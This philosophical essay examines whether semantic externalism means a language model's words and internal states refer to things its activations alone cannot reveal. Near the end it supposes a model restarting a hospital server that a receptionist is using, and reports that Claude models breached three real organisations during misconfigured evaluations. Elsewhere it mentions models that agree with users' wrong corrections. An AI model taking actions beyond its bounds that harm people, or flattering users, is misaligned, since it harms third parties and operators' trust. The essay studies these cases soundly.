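In another version of the story, some people can tell the substances apart. On Twin Earth, molybdenum is as common as aluminium is here, people make pots from it, and the names of the two metals are switched. A metallurgist from either planet could easily discover the switch, but Oscar and Twin Oscar know nothing about metals. They can be in the same internal state when they talk about "aluminium" pots, even though Oscar is talking about aluminium and Twin Oscar about molybdenum.

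Putnam also said that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech, and that his concept of one was exactly the same as his concept of the other. His word "elm" still applied to elms and his word "beech" to beeches, because other people in his community could tell the trees apart, an arrangement he called the division of linguistic labour. To rule out a hidden difference in his mind between the two words, he imagined a Twin Earth where the names of the trees are switched. His double there is identical to him molecule for molecule, but means beech when he says "elm". Putnam concluded that "'meanings' just ain't in the head".

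Some philosophers dispute his judgement about 1750. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Eddy Zemach doubted whether pointing at a sample could single out H₂O before anyone knew any chemistry. D. H. Mellor objected that people choose their samples to fit an existing usage. If they are right, "water" may have covered both liquids in 1750, and the Oscars may have meant the same by it. Experimental philosophers who tested such cases also found that people's intuitions differ. A bare majority in the 2009 survey of philosophers favoured externalism, so the philosopher Sawyer's remark to the New Statesman (2025) that "we're all externalists now" overstates the agreement.

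### When meaning and content come apart

deRosset (2022), in lecture notes on the argument, separates out a weaker conclusion, which is that a speaker's psychological state doesn't determine the extension of her words. To conclude that it doesn't determine their *meaning* either, we need assumption 2. Putnam kept a modified form of that assumption and gave up assumption 1. Someone could instead keep assumption 1 and say that the Oscars mean the same by "water" in one sense of "meaning", though not a sense that determines what the word is true of.

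The argument also leaves open what the Oscars' internal states represent. If the content of a state is narrow, so that duplicates always share it, then the Oscars' states have the same content when they say "the water is cold", even though their sentences have different meanings. If the content is wide, Oscar's state represents that H₂O is cold, Twin Oscar's represents that XYZ is cold, and each man's sentence can mean exactly what his state represents.

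McDowell (1992), in *Putnam on Mind and Meaning*, took the second option, arguing that we can keep both assumptions Putnam attacked if we stop thinking of the mind as narrow. Knowing what "water" means would still be a psychological state, but one that Oscar and Twin Oscar don't share. Tyler Burge and others extended externalism from words to beliefs. So using Twin Earth to separate a model's output meaning from the content of its internal states also requires a reason to think that at least some of that content is narrow.

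One argument that Oscar and Twin Oscar share some content, called narrow content, comes from causal explanation. When Oscar is thirsty and believes that there is water in a jug, he reaches for the jug, and Twin Oscar does the same. Jerry Fodor put the argument forward in 1987. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets it out, people's beliefs and desires cause their actions, and a thing's causal powers depend only on its intrinsic properties. Lifting a heavy weight on the Moon doesn't make an astronaut stronger than someone who can't lift it on Earth, because we have to compare their strength in the same surroundings. By that test, the Oscars have the same causal powers, so the content that explains their actions must be the same too. Burge denied that causal powers are always independent of surroundings. He argued that biologists would distinguish a heart from an organ for pumping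 waste by what each normally does, even though the two might be interchangeable in surgery. Fodor later gave up the idea that psychology needs narrow content.

Frege's puzzle gives another reason to posit narrow content. In Saul Kripke's example, Pierre grows up in France with a belief he expresses as "Londres est jolie". He later moves to London, learns English without translating, and comes to believe that London is not pretty, never realising that it is the city he calls "Londres". As with Hesperus and Phosphorus, the wide contents of his beliefs make him look inconsistent, although he has reasoned well. A natural response is that the beliefs also have narrow contents, which don't conflict.

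### Narrow content as a function

Theories with two parts accept that ordinary content is wide and add a narrow content alongside it. In one version, by Stephen White and Fodor, narrow content is a function that takes an environment and returns a wide content. If N is the function for the Oscars' shared concept of water, then:

N(Earth) = H₂O

N(Twin Earth) = XYZ

The Oscars share N, and their environments supply the rest.

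David Kaplan's account of words such as "I" and "now" is the model for this idea. Kaplan distinguished a word's *character*, the rule for using it, from its *content*, what it contributes to a sentence on a particular occasion. The rule for "I" is that it refers to whoever is speaking. If Anna and Ben both say "I am hungry", they follow the same rule but say different things, and one may be right while the other is wrong. If Ben then tells Anna "you are hungry", he follows a different rule and says what she said. A character is therefore a function from contexts to contents. (What Kaplan called content corresponds to wide content here.)

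If someone moved Oscar to Twin Earth while he slept, "I" would refer to him as usual when he woke, but "water" wouldn't refer to XYZ straight away. If he looked at the nearest lake and thought it contained water, he would be wrong. N therefore has to take account of where a thinker acquired a concept as well as where he is now. White handled this in two steps, one for the context in which someone acquires a concept and one for the context in which he uses it.

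In *Narrow Content*, his 2018 review of a book of the same name, Chalmers describes another two-part theory, which he shares with David Lewis and Frank Jackson. It is a form of *two-dimensional semantics*, in which a word has two functions, called intensions, that determine what it refers to in different possible worlds.

The *primary intension* treats a world as a hypothesis about how things actually are. If it turns out that our lakes have held XYZ all along, then "water" has referred to XYZ all along. The *secondary intension* takes the actual facts as settled and asks what the word refers to in worlds that might have existed but don't. Since our water is H₂O, a world whose lakes held XYZ would be a world without water in its lakes. For "water", this gives:

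| Liquid in the lakes | Primary intension, for both Oscars | Secondary intension, for Oscar | Secondary intension, for Twin Oscar |
|---|---|---|---|
| H₂O | H₂O | H₂O | XYZ |
| XYZ | XYZ | H₂O | XYZ |

In the secondary columns, the word refers to any of that liquid in the given world, even if the lakes there contain something else. Earth and Twin Earth are two planets in one universe, so the primary intension needs more than a description of a whole world. It uses *centred worlds*, each consisting of a world, an individual and a time. The centre specifies which kind of lake the thinker is near.

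The two intensions also help with Frege's puzzle. "Water is H₂O" is informative because its primary intension excludes the hypothesis that the lakes hold XYZ. Its secondary intension for Oscar excludes nothing, since water couldn't have been a different substance. Similarly, the primary intension of "Hesperus is Phosphorus" excludes the hypothesis that the evening light and the morning light come from two bodies. Primary intensions therefore play much of the role Frege gave to senses, while secondary intensions depend on what the words actually refer to.

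### Two models trained on two planets

*Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (2024) imagines two physically identical thinkers that deal only in language, one on Earth and one on Twin Earth. The word "water" refers to H₂O when the first uses it and to XYZ when the second does. The paper finds no obvious reason why the referents of language models' words, if they have any, couldn't depend on the environment in the same way.

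Suppose that engineers on each planet train a model on all the English texts written there before 1750. They must leave out later texts, because those would contain different chemistry. Suppose that the two collections match character for character, and that the engineers present the texts in the same order. They also use the same seed, the number from which a computer generates a model's random starting weights, and hardware that rounds every calculation identically. If θₜ stands for the weights after t steps of training and xₜ for the next batch of text, each step computes new weights by a rule of the form

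θₜ₊₁ = f(θₜ, xₜ).

The models start from the same weights θ₀ and receive the same batches, so their weights stay identical throughout training. When both read "The water is", their activations match at every layer, and both may continue with "cold". But people who drank, sailed on and washed in H₂O wrote one model's training texts, and people who did the same with XYZ wrote the other's. On the Twin Earth view, the word "water" refers to different liquids in the two models' outputs.

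A researcher who inspects the activations can still find out whether the state that goes with "water" also becomes active for "rain" and "river", whether it differs from the state for "gin", and whether suppressing it makes the model stop predicting that people will drink. She can also test whether the model connects water with ice, or distinguishes real water from something that only looks like it. These are facts about how the state works in the network, and they are the same for both models.

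The researcher can't find out from the activations which liquid the word refers to. Suppose an engineer on Earth trains a probe on the Earth model to detect passages about H₂O, using labels from a chemist who knows which liquid the old writers drank. Even if the probe were right every time on Earth, it would give the same answers on the Twin Earth model and be wrong every time it reported H₂O. An intervention wouldn't help either, because the researcher would replace a list of numbers with an identical list and nothing would change. The swap between "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" could reveal a difference in sense because the two states were different patterns. A verbalizer trained on Earth would describe both activations as about "water", which in the researcher's English means H₂O.

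Training on modern chemistry would make the two models differ, since one model's training text would contain "H₂O" where the other's contained a different formula. Researchers could then inspect the models to find which formula each associates with "water". But the formula is also text, so someone could ask the same question about what "hydrogen" and "oxygen" refer to.

Less exotic cases are common in ordinary software. Suppose two customers of the same company send its model an identical message: "Anna missed the deadline. Please write to her." Nothing else in the two conversations differs. The model computes the same activations for both, apart from small rounding differences, and may write the same reply, "Dear Anna, you missed the deadline." The customers have different colleagues called Anna, so the replies are about different people. A researcher who saw only the activations could work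 out that the model was writing to someone called Anna about a deadline, but not which Anna.

### Three ways to allow for the environment

Chalmers proposes interpreting AI systems in terms of what they believe and want. He discusses externalism as an objection to this proposal and offers three ways to accommodate it.

The first is to give the interpreter facts about the environment as well as the network. The twin models' training texts are identical, so the interpreter would also have to know who wrote them and what those people were writing about. Chalmers sees two difficulties. It isn't obvious in advance how to specify the environment, and sometimes nobody knows the relevant facts. In 1750, for example, nobody knew the chemical composition of water. The case of the two Annas is easy because the customers' records would identify them.

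Researchers could also study only narrow content and leave out reference. Chalmers thinks this may be enough for many interpretability purposes. To predict whether a model will recommend drinking from a lake, a researcher needs to know how the model connects lakes, water and thirst, and these connections are the same on both planets. Narrow content isn't enough when she needs to know which person, medicine or bank account a model's plan concerns.

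The third option is a compromise. The interpreter uses environmental facts where they are available and relatively narrow descriptions where they aren't. Chalmers suggests replacing "water" with "the clear liquid around here", usually without much loss of explanatory power. The thought-log entry "the clear liquid around here is cold" would then fit both twin models, whereas "H₂O is cold" would fit only one.

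The description "clear liquid" also fits gin, so a fuller one might mention the rain and the lakes. "Around here" is harder to interpret, because a language model may run far from any lake, and the person reading the log may be on another planet. In the twin-model example, "here" has to mean the surroundings of the people who wrote the training texts.

### Is narrow content really content?

A thought's content normally determines what would make the thought true, but the function N alone does not. Suppose Oscar and Twin Oscar both think "Lake Superior is full of water", and the lake is full of XYZ. Twin Oscar is right and Oscar is wrong, although their thoughts have the same narrow content. Fodor acknowledged this difficulty. If narrow content can't be true or false, perhaps it is only a rule for finding contents, as the character of "I" is a rule for finding a person.

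Defenders reply that we can derive truth conditions from the function. Take a thinker in front of a beaker who thinks "that beaker contains water". For each environment in which he might have acquired his concept of water, work out what his thought would mean there, and then ask whether a thought with that meaning would be true there:

| Liquid he learned to call "water" | Liquid in the beaker | Is his thought true? |
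|---|---|---|
| XYZ | XYZ | Yes |
| H₂O | H₂O | Yes |
| H₂O | Sulphuric acid | No |

The answers together give what philosophers call the *diagonal proposition*. It has truth conditions, and the thinker can have a thought with this content without knowing any chemistry.

Ned Block and Robert Stalnaker objected that the procedure depends on what we keep the same from one environment to the next. If we keep only the vehicle (the mental symbols) the same, we have to include environments in which those symbols mean that dogs have fur. If we keep the wide content the same, we exclude Twin Earth. If we keep the narrow content the same, we already need to know what it is, which is what the procedure is meant to find. The same problem arises in neural networks. A list of numbers that has something to do with water in one network could have any other role in a network with different weights, so asking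 what that list means across all possible networks would be pointless. We could keep the whole network the same, as the twin-model example does, but we would still have to decide which of its possible environments to consider.

To find a thought's narrow content without deriving it from wide content, Chalmers would describe a possible situation in full, suppose that it is actual, and ask whether the thought would then be true. A researcher could try something similar with a language model by asking it, "If the liquid in all the lakes turns out to be XYZ, do the lakes contain water?" The answer would be some evidence about the model's concept of water, but it would also depend on how well the model understands hypothetical questions. The question also contains words such as "liquid", whose reference may depend on the environment.

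### Putting narrow content into words

This problem matters especially for direct mapping. If English words have wide contents, no English sentence has exactly the narrow content of a state, and Fodor concluded that narrow content may be impossible to express. Replacing "water" with "the colourless, odourless liquid that fills the lakes" doesn't help if "liquid" and "lake" have wide contents too. On a strange enough Twin Earth, people might use "liquid" for very fine grains of a solid.

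Valerie Walker and Stephen Stich proposed a notation in which a sentence in brackets covers every state with that sentence's wide content, along with the states of internal duplicates. "[Water is wet]" would cover both Oscars. It would also cover an expert chemist who believes that water is wet, even though her concept of water differs greatly from Oscar's. The notation is therefore too coarse to explain why she and Oscar reason differently.

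A more modest reply is that contents can be more or less narrow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests judging this by how different a world must be from ours to contain an internal duplicate who lacks the content. "The liquid in the lakes is cold" is narrower than "H₂O is cold" because it would misdescribe a duplicate's state only on a much stranger Twin Earth. An engineer who never encounters such strange cases can use the description without trouble. Direct mapping would then be an approximation, and she could improve it by replacing the words that depend most on facts she doesn't know.

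### Mirror Man

Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne (2020) argue against narrow content in *Précis of narrow content*, a summary of the book that Chalmers reviewed. They call a way of assigning contents to thoughts narrow if it depends only on what the thoughts are like in themselves and how they relate to the rest of the thinker's inner life. Some narrow assignments exist, since we could assign the same content to every possible thought. They ask whether any narrow assignment is useful, and in particular whether its contents, together with the circumstances in which thoughts occur, correctly determine which thoughts are true.

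Suppose two duplicates in the same world are sitting in identical offices, and each thinks "I am in room 250". Only one is right, so the circumstances must include the thinker as well as the world. They must also include the time. Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne's Loop Lady has an inner life that repeats itself exactly, and a thought of hers can be true on one occasion and false on another. A world together with a thinker and a time is a centred world, which two-dimensional semantics already uses.

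Their next example shows that appealing to centred worlds also fails. Mirror Man has a perfectly symmetrical body and brain. He seems to see the same person, Kit, on his left and on his right, and each half of his brain thinks "Kit is human". The figure on the left is a man, but the one on the right is a waxwork. The two thoughts match in every internal respect, so a narrow assignment has to give them the same content. They also have the same thinker, time and world, but one is true and the other is false.

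Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne accept that adding the individual thought itself to the circumstances avoids the contradiction, but they worry that it makes the requirement too easy to meet. If the circumstances can include anything, we could give every thought the same content and explain all differences in truth by differences in circumstances. Narrow content would also fail to explain a difference in Mirror Man's reasoning. His left-hand thought entails itself but not his right-hand thought, even though the two have the same narrow content.

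Chalmers agrees that the example defeats Lewis's version of centred worlds, but he denies that it shows that content depends on the environment. He imagines a symmetrical thinker in a symmetrical galaxy in an asymmetrical universe. The same reasoning would imply that the contents of the man's thoughts depend on something outside his galaxy, which is hard to believe. Chalmers thinks that content depends on *particular* things, which can be inside the thinker. The thought on the left might represent roughly "whatever causes this very thought is human", and the thought on the right would represent the same about itself. Duplicates wouldn't share such contents, so the contents aren't narrow in Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne's sense, but they don't depend on the surroundings either. Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne call them "quasi-narrow" and suspect that the category is too permissive to be of much interest.

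Other philosophers disagree about how much damage the example does. Jerzak (2020), in *Review of Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne's Narrow Content*, calls it a "formidable stumbling-block" for future internalists. *Reflections on Mirror Man* (2021) distinguishes five interpretations of the case and argues that internalism survives all of them. Sawyer (2020), in *The nature of content*, objects that the book treats thoughts involving words like "I" and "that" the same as other thoughts, and that this makes many of its examples irrelevant. Byrne (2020), in *Comment on Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne, Narrow Content*, also thinks the book uses the wrong framework, but argues that a more traditional one strengthens the case against internalism.

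A perfectly symmetrical person is far-fetched, but the two messages about Anna come close to the same situation. Suppose the model handles both messages at once, and one Anna missed her deadline while the other met it. If we count the model as a single thinker, it is in the same state twice at the same time, and what it writes is true in one conversation and false in the other. Anandi Hattiangadi suggested treating the halves of Mirror Man's brain as two thinkers, and we could likewise treat each conversation as a separate thinker. A researcher who records an activation would then also need to record which conversation it came from.

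## The view that meaning and content both depend on the world

Tyler Burge argued in 1979 that internal duplicates can differ in what they think as well as in what their words mean. This goes further than Putnam's story, in which Oscar and Twin Oscar mean different liquids by "water" but could still be said to think the same thing. Burge's best-known example is set on Earth and involves a man with a slightly mistaken idea of a disease.

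### Arthritis in the thigh

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a man named Larry who has had arthritis for years. He knows that it can be very painful and thinks it is better to have arthritis than pancreatic cancer. He also wrongly believes that he has arthritis in his thigh. When a doctor tells him that arthritis affects only the joints, he accepts the correction.

Burge then imagines a situation in which Larry's body, experiences and habits are exactly as before, but other people use one word differently. Doctors, dictionaries and ordinary speakers also apply "arthritis" to various other rheumatoid ailments, including whatever is wrong with Larry's thigh. We can call this wider condition "tharthritis". When Larry says "I have arthritis in my thigh" in this situation, he is right.

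We can set out the argument in four steps:

1. Larry's thigh is in the same condition in both situations.
2. His belief about it is false in the actual situation and true in the imagined one.
3. If the two beliefs had the same content, they would both be true or both be false.
4. So their contents differ, although nothing inside Larry does.

On Twin Earth there is a different liquid in the lakes. Here the only difference is in how other people use a word. (Defenders of narrow content can accept the conclusion for ordinary content and still hold that the two beliefs share a narrow content as well.)

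Burge moves from words to thoughts by assuming, as Frege did, that the sentence after "Larry believes that" gives the content of Larry's belief. If that sentence means different things in the two communities, the beliefs differ too. In Burge's externalism, therefore, the content of a belief matches the meaning of the sentence that reports it, and both depend on other people.

Tim Crane objected that Larry has exactly the same dispositions in both situations, so we have no reason to give him two different concepts. In Crane's view, Larry has the concept of tharthritis in both, so his belief about his thigh was true all along, and the doctor only taught him how other people use a word. The drawback of this reply is that Larry and his doctor never disagreed about his thigh, and Larry's earlier beliefs about his joints weren't about arthritis either. The same would be true of anyone who talks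 about a disease without fully understanding it.

Larry's readiness to accept correction supports Burge's reading, because it suggests that he meant to use the word as doctors do. The same readiness would be weaker evidence from a language model, because a model that has learned to agree with its users might accept a wrong correction as readily as a right one.

Donald Davidson compared thoughts to sunburn to explain how their content can depend on the surroundings while the thoughts themselves are in the head. Sunburn is on the skin, but a mark there is sunburn only if the sun caused it. Two marks could therefore look the same under a microscope even though only one is sunburn.

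### Senses that need an object

Gareth Evans, in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), and John McDowell showed how someone could accept externalism and remain a Fregean. They held that some senses are ways of presenting one particular object and couldn't exist without that object.

Suppose Anna looks at a cup and thinks "that cup is chipped". In another house, her duplicate looks at a different cup with an identical chip. On this account they think different thoughts, since each thought depends on the cup its thinker sees. If another duplicate is hallucinating a cup, "that cup" refers to nothing, so she isn't having a thought of this kind, even though it seems to her that she is. She may still have other thoughts, such as that there is a cup on the table.

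Senses of this kind can still solve Frege's puzzle. If Anna sees one cup both directly and in a mirror, without realising it is the same cup, she can think, "This one is chipped and that one isn't." She has two senses for one object, as with Hesperus and Phosphorus.

Output meaning and internal content can be the same even if both depend on the world. When Anna says "that cup is chipped", her sentence means exactly what she thinks, but a complete description of her brain wouldn't show which cup she is thinking about. If the same is true of a language model, researchers are right to expect its words and its internal states to match, but they can't find out what either is about from the activations alone.

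Paul Boghossian used the hallucination case to argue against externalism in general. In his Dry Earth thought experiment, our duplicates have the illusion that a clear liquid fills their lakes and flows from their taps. The externalist must explain what these duplicates are thinking when they seem to think about water, and Boghossian argues that every available answer is implausible. Other philosophers have defended externalism against his argument. The problem also arises for language models, because people often give them prompts about things that don't exist.

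### Externalism without human conditions

In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) apply externalism to SmartCredit, an imaginary neural network that a bank uses to assess loan applications. SmartCredit rates a customer called Lucie as high risk, and Cappelen and Dever ask what makes its output mean that Lucie is high risk.

For some programs, the computation shows what the output is about. A program might divide 5009 by every whole number from 2 to 5008 and print "5009 is a prime number" if none of them goes in exactly. Its output is about primes because the program tests whether 5009 meets the definition of a prime. SmartCredit's millions of calculations don't correspond to a definition of credit risk, and Cappelen and Dever think that researchers who search those calculations for content are looking in the wrong place. They compare this to examining a banknote's atoms, molecules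 and threads to find out what makes it valuable, when its value depends on how people use it.

The comparison with banknotes supports a weaker conclusion than the one Cappelen and Dever draw. They conclude that we can discover what an AI system's outputs mean only by looking at external factors, but earlier they allow that internal states may help determine content. A cashier who checks a banknote for forgery learns something important from the paper it is printed on, as long as she already knows what genuine notes are like. Cappelen and Dever also admit that their theory doesn't explain why SmartCredit rejected Lucie. To find out whether the reason was her income or her late card payments, someone would have to vary her data or study what the network did with it.

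Their other main claim is that existing externalist theories are too closely tied to human life. In Saul Kripke's account of names, parents name a baby, other people pick up the name intending to use it for the same person, and a chain of such uses connects later speakers to her. SmartCredit has no intentions and never points at anything. Cappelen and Dever therefore look for a more abstract pattern that both people and machines can fit.

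For SmartCredit, they suggest that training serves as the naming ceremony. People label old cases as high or low risk, a scoring function rewards the network for matching the labels, and the network adjusts its weights. Its outputs are about high risk because training scored it on identifying high risk.

It can be unclear what SmartCredit represents when some of its training cases are mislabeled or invented. Suppose a programmer, Pat, wrongly labels three people as high risk. Does SmartCredit then represent being high risk, or being high risk *or one of those three people*? If Pat invents some extra cases, there are no facts about whether the people in them repaid their loans, so the network may have learned to detect people whom Pat would consider risky.

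The choice of scoring function can matter as well. If the network assigns probability p to a high-risk case being high risk, two common penalties are

Brier penalty = (1 − p)²

log-loss penalty = −log p.

When p falls from 0.01 to 0.001, the Brier penalty rises by less than 2%, while the log-loss penalty rises by 50%. Training with log-loss therefore discourages confident mistakes more strongly. Suppose SmartCredit makes most of its confident mistakes about bitcoin speculators. A theory of content that takes one penalty as its standard might imply that the network represents high risk, while a theory that uses the other might imply that the network represents being either a bitcoin speculator or high risk for some other reason.

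Cappelen and Dever choose between such theories by adapting Timothy Williamson's principle of favouring theories of reference that give the thinker as much knowledge as possible. They instead favour theories that give the most knowledge to the people interpreting the system. In the bitcoin case, what the network represents depends on how many speculators apply for loans and on the bank's policy towards them. The bank could apparently change what its network represents just by changing its lending policy, which is hard to accept if content is supposed to explain what the network does.

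### Two ways for training to supply content

In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) ask how the lists of numbers that language models compute with could refer to things in the world, rather than only relate to other numbers. They want an account in which meaning doesn't depend on an interpreter. They don't claim that models understand what they write.

In their account, an internal state has to carry information about something, the system has to use that information, and the state has to have the *function* of carrying it. A state gets its function from its history. For example, the function of a heart is to pump blood because hearts exist today as a result of past hearts pumping blood.

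A model has only indirect access to the world, but so do people when they learn from others. Most of us have never been near enriched uranium, yet we can think and talk about it because somebody told us about it. The people who wrote a model's training text give the model the same kind of link to the world.

It is harder to see how a system trained to predict the next word could have states whose function concerns anything except words. Coelho Mollo and Millière's main answer is preference fine-tuning, in which developers train a model further on people's judgements about which of two responses is better. In their example, the judges prefer the more accurate response, so training makes accurate responses more likely and thus favours internal states that help the model produce them. Those states acquire the function of tracking the facts, and they keep that function even when the model makes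 a mistake, just as a heart that pumps badly still has the function of pumping.

But judges can reward only what they believe is accurate. If they share a false belief about a medicine, training favours states that help the model repeat it. Perhaps the function of those states is to track the judges' opinions, much as SmartCredit might track Pat's. Coelho Mollo and Millière's account works best where judges check responses against reliable evidence, because the facts then explain why some responses received better ratings.

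Jumbly Grindrod raised a different objection, that fine-tuning is a relatively marginal part of training and isn't why language models are so impressive, so it would be odd if it made the difference between having meaning and lacking it. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that being impressive and having meaning are separate matters, since some simple animals have states that represent things, and a complex system could produce impressive outputs without such states. This seems right, though it leaves open which of a model's many states gain a new function from fine-tuning.

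They also argue, more cautiously, that predicting text can be enough in limited domains. Because there are many more descriptions than situations, a model can often predict text more efficiently by tracking the situation than by memorising descriptions. Their main evidence is Othello-GPT, a model trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Its activations encoded whether each square was empty, held one of the current player's pieces or held one of the opponent's. When researchers changed the encoding of a square from the opponent's piece to the current player's, the model predicted moves that would be legal on the altered board.

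Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that games are a special case, with fixed pieces and exact rules, and that ordinary text is much messier. The experiment also shows only that the model tracks a structure. If people on another planet played a game with the same structure by switching lamps on and off, and wrote down their moves in the same notation, a model trained on their games could have the same activations as Othello-GPT. To know whether a model tracks discs or lamps, we would have to know where its lists of moves came from.

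Coelho Mollo and Millière's account implies that two models with identical weights can differ in what their internal states represent. Suppose developers train one model normally, and an untrained model happens to start with exactly the same weights. Both write the same sentences, but on this account the untrained model's internal states represent nothing, because it has no history to give them functions. Even brief training would start to change that. In another version, the duplicate goes through pre-training but not fine-tuning, and happens to end up with the fine-tuned model's weights. It then has only the content that pre-training can supply.

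### How inherited reference guides a model

A history of use may explain why a model's word "Paris" refers to Paris, but it doesn't explain how the model produces sensible text about the city. Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, tries to explain this with the idea of a *referential profile*. A person's profile for Paris includes descriptions, memories, inferences, feelings and ways of correcting mistakes, which all help her keep track of the city. Two people's profiles can differ greatly and still overlap enough for them to talk about Paris together.

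Language models don't have memories of Paris, but Rhee argues that they inherit part of such profiles from text, along this chain:

world → human practices → language → training data → weights → activations → scores for the next word

Each training step raises the score of the correct next word and lowers the scores of all the others, most of all those that the model had wrongly considered likely. A passage about the French capital therefore strengthens the link between "Paris" and "France", and also teaches the model that "Texas" doesn't belong there. When the model later reads a prompt, attention adjusts the activations for "Paris" to suit the other words. The model then computes a score for each candidate word v:

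score(v) = h · e(v) + b(v)

Here h is the final activation vector, e(v) is a vector the model has learned for the word v, b(v) is a constant, and the dot product measures how well the two vectors align. After "Paris is the capital of", h should align well with the vector for "France". If the prompt is about Paris, Texas, h should align with the vectors for different words. Rhee suggests that models often make things up because they activate the wrong profile.

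As evidence, Rhee cites the Golden Gate Bridge unit in Claude 3 Sonnet, which is associated with the whole name even though the model receives the name as several tokens. Rhee also cites research on BERT, an earlier language model, that identified neurons that help the model express particular facts. A fact such as Paris being the capital of France can be put in different words, so Rhee takes the finding as evidence of more than sensitivity to a fixed phrase.

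These experiments support the claim that models have organised, usable information about bridges and cities. They don't show which bridge or city the information is about, because a model with the same internals, trained on another planet's texts, would respond to the same interventions in the same way. Rhee's proposal is therefore best understood as an addition to externalism. The chain back to the world determines what a profile is about, and the profile explains how the model uses what it has inherited. Rhee claims only that models may have a derivative kind of reference, which depends on human practice.

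### What interpretability would need as input

If externalists are right, an interpreter needs more than a model's weights and activations.

| Information | What it helps to establish | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The corpus | Who wrote the training text, and about what | Whether a list of moves records games with discs or with lamps |
| The training history | Which labels, judgements and scores shaped the model | Whether SmartCredit learned from real defaults or from Pat's guesses |
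| The deployment setting | Which people, places and machines the model is dealing with | Whether "safe" means safe in Oslo or safe in Stockholm |

The last example comes from Cappelen and Dever, who imagine a program called Lockdown that shows users whether it is safe to go outdoors. Its output "safe" is about the place it is assessing, so the same word can be true of Oslo and false of Stockholm.

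They also imagine a network that learns to recognise ducks on a computer in Oslo, and ask whether a copy emailed to Austin is still about ducks. Saying no would be very inconvenient, since companies run many copies of the models they train. But an interpreter can say yes only if she knows that the program in Austin is a copy, and she can't tell that from its weights, because another network could have reached the same values by chance.

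It is also hard to say where a model ends. Gertler argues that no way of dividing internal from external properties correctly sorts the views philosophers regard as internalist and externalist. A similar problem arises in practice with deployed models, which may query a database or use other programs while generating text. An interpreter can avoid the general dispute by stating exactly what she recorded and what she left out.

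### One server in a test and another in a hospital

Suppose a company tests a model by asking it to look after a computer. The prompt includes a status report and the sentence "Nobody is using the server." The model replies, "I will restart the server." The computer is simulated, so restarting it harms no one.

Later, a hospital gives the same model the same prompt, but the status report now comes from the machine that handles its appointments. We can assume that every activation is the same. The model gives the same reply, but the sentence about nobody using the server is now false, because a receptionist is using it to book a patient in.

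| | Test | Hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt, activations and reply | Same | Same |
| What "the server" refers to | The simulated machine | The appointments machine |
| "Nobody is using the server" | True | False |
| Result of a restart | Nothing important | The receptionist loses her connection |

On the externalist view, the two replies mean different things, and if the model has a plan in each case, the plans differ in content too. The meaning of each reply can still match the content of the internal state that produced it. A probe for "the model is about to restart a server" would be correct both times, but a probe for "the model is about to restart a hospital's server" would have to give the same answer both times, so it would be wrong once.

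The activations might show whether the model *takes* the situation to be a test, and this could be the most useful thing a researcher learns from them. But if the model does take it to be a test, it does so in both cases and is right only in the first, so she needs the deployment records to know whether it is right.

She also can't rely on the exercise being called a test. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations (Anadolu Agency, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*).

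In a misconfigured test, it may be unclear what "the server" refers to. The person who wrote the prompt had the simulated machine in mind, but the status report might come from a real one. Evans held that the information someone associates with a name is about its *dominant source*, the thing most of the important information comes from, even if much of that information is false. If the report does come from a real machine, his idea suggests that the model's state is about that machine. Someone who gives more weight to the writer's intentions would say the words refer to the simulation. Output meaning and content could then differ, even though both depend on the world. They are sure to match only if the same facts about the world determine both.

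If the status report is entirely made up, there may be no machine at all, not even a simulated one. This is a small-scale version of the Dry Earth case. A follower of Evans and McDowell could say that the model has no thought about a particular server but may still represent that some server needs restarting.

### Can shared states explain everything?

In both settings, the same activations led the model to write "I will restart the server." The difference in content therefore explains nothing, according to the causal argument for narrow content. This argument is stronger for language models than for people because we can run the same computation twice.

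Externalists can reply that the answer depends on what we want to explain. The activations explain why the model wrote those words. They don't explain why a receptionist lost her connection, because the same activations had no such effect in the test. To explain the lost connection, we need to know which machine the model was connected to. An opponent could answer that the explanation needs only the shared activations and a fact about the connection, not wide content. That is enough if we care only about causes and effects.

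Wide content is more useful for explaining mistakes. Cappelen and Dever discuss an image classifier that blinks when it detects a stop sign. Changes to a picture that are too slight for people to notice can stop it from blinking. Perhaps the classifier responds to some complicated pixel property that pictures of stop signs usually have. That property would explain both when the classifier blinks and when it doesn't. But if we described the classifier only in those terms, we could never say that it had missed a stop sign. To count its failure to blink as a mistake, we have to treat the blink as being about stop signs.

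Coelho Mollo and Millière's appeal to history also allows content to explain why a model has a particular state. If a state survived training because it helped the model give accurate answers about medicines, its connection with medicines is part of the explanation. But the duplicate that got its weights by luck would behave just as well, so this history explains how the state arose, not how it works now. What duplicates share is enough to predict a model's next sentence, but an engineer who wants to know whether that sentence is true, or whom it might harm, needs wide content as well.

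### When reference changes

If Oscar woke up on Twin Earth and stayed there, his word "water" would still refer to H₂O at first. Many philosophers think that after enough years of drinking, washing in and talking about XYZ, he would come to refer to XYZ instead, without noticing any change. They call this *slow switching*. In the server example, by contrast, the reference of "the server" changes as soon as the setting does.

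Cappelen and Dever apply a case from Evans to AI. A young man nicknamed Turnip leaves his village. Many years later another man arrives, and the older villagers mistake him for Turnip. At first, when they use the name, they say false things about the man who left. As they get to know the newcomer, he becomes the main source of what they associate with the name, and eventually "Turnip" refers to him.

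Retraining could have the same effect on a model. Suppose a company's model learns from internal documents about a machine called Atlas. The company scraps the machine, gives its name to the replacement, and regularly retrains the model on new documents. After enough retraining, the model's word "Atlas" refers to the new machine, though nobody could name the exact day this happened. This isn't a strong objection to externalism, since many ordinary changes, such as a village growing into a town, also lack a sharp boundary.

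The effect on reasoning is more troubling. Halfway through the change, the model might reason that Atlas got a new fan in March, that Atlas is overheating today, and therefore that the new fan isn't working. If the first statement is about the old machine and the second is about the new one, the conclusion doesn't follow, although the argument looks valid. Boghossian raised this problem for people who change environments without knowing it. One reply is that "Atlas" refers to the same machine throughout the argument, so the argument is valid but one of its premises is false. Either way, the model can't detect the mistake by examining its own reasoning.

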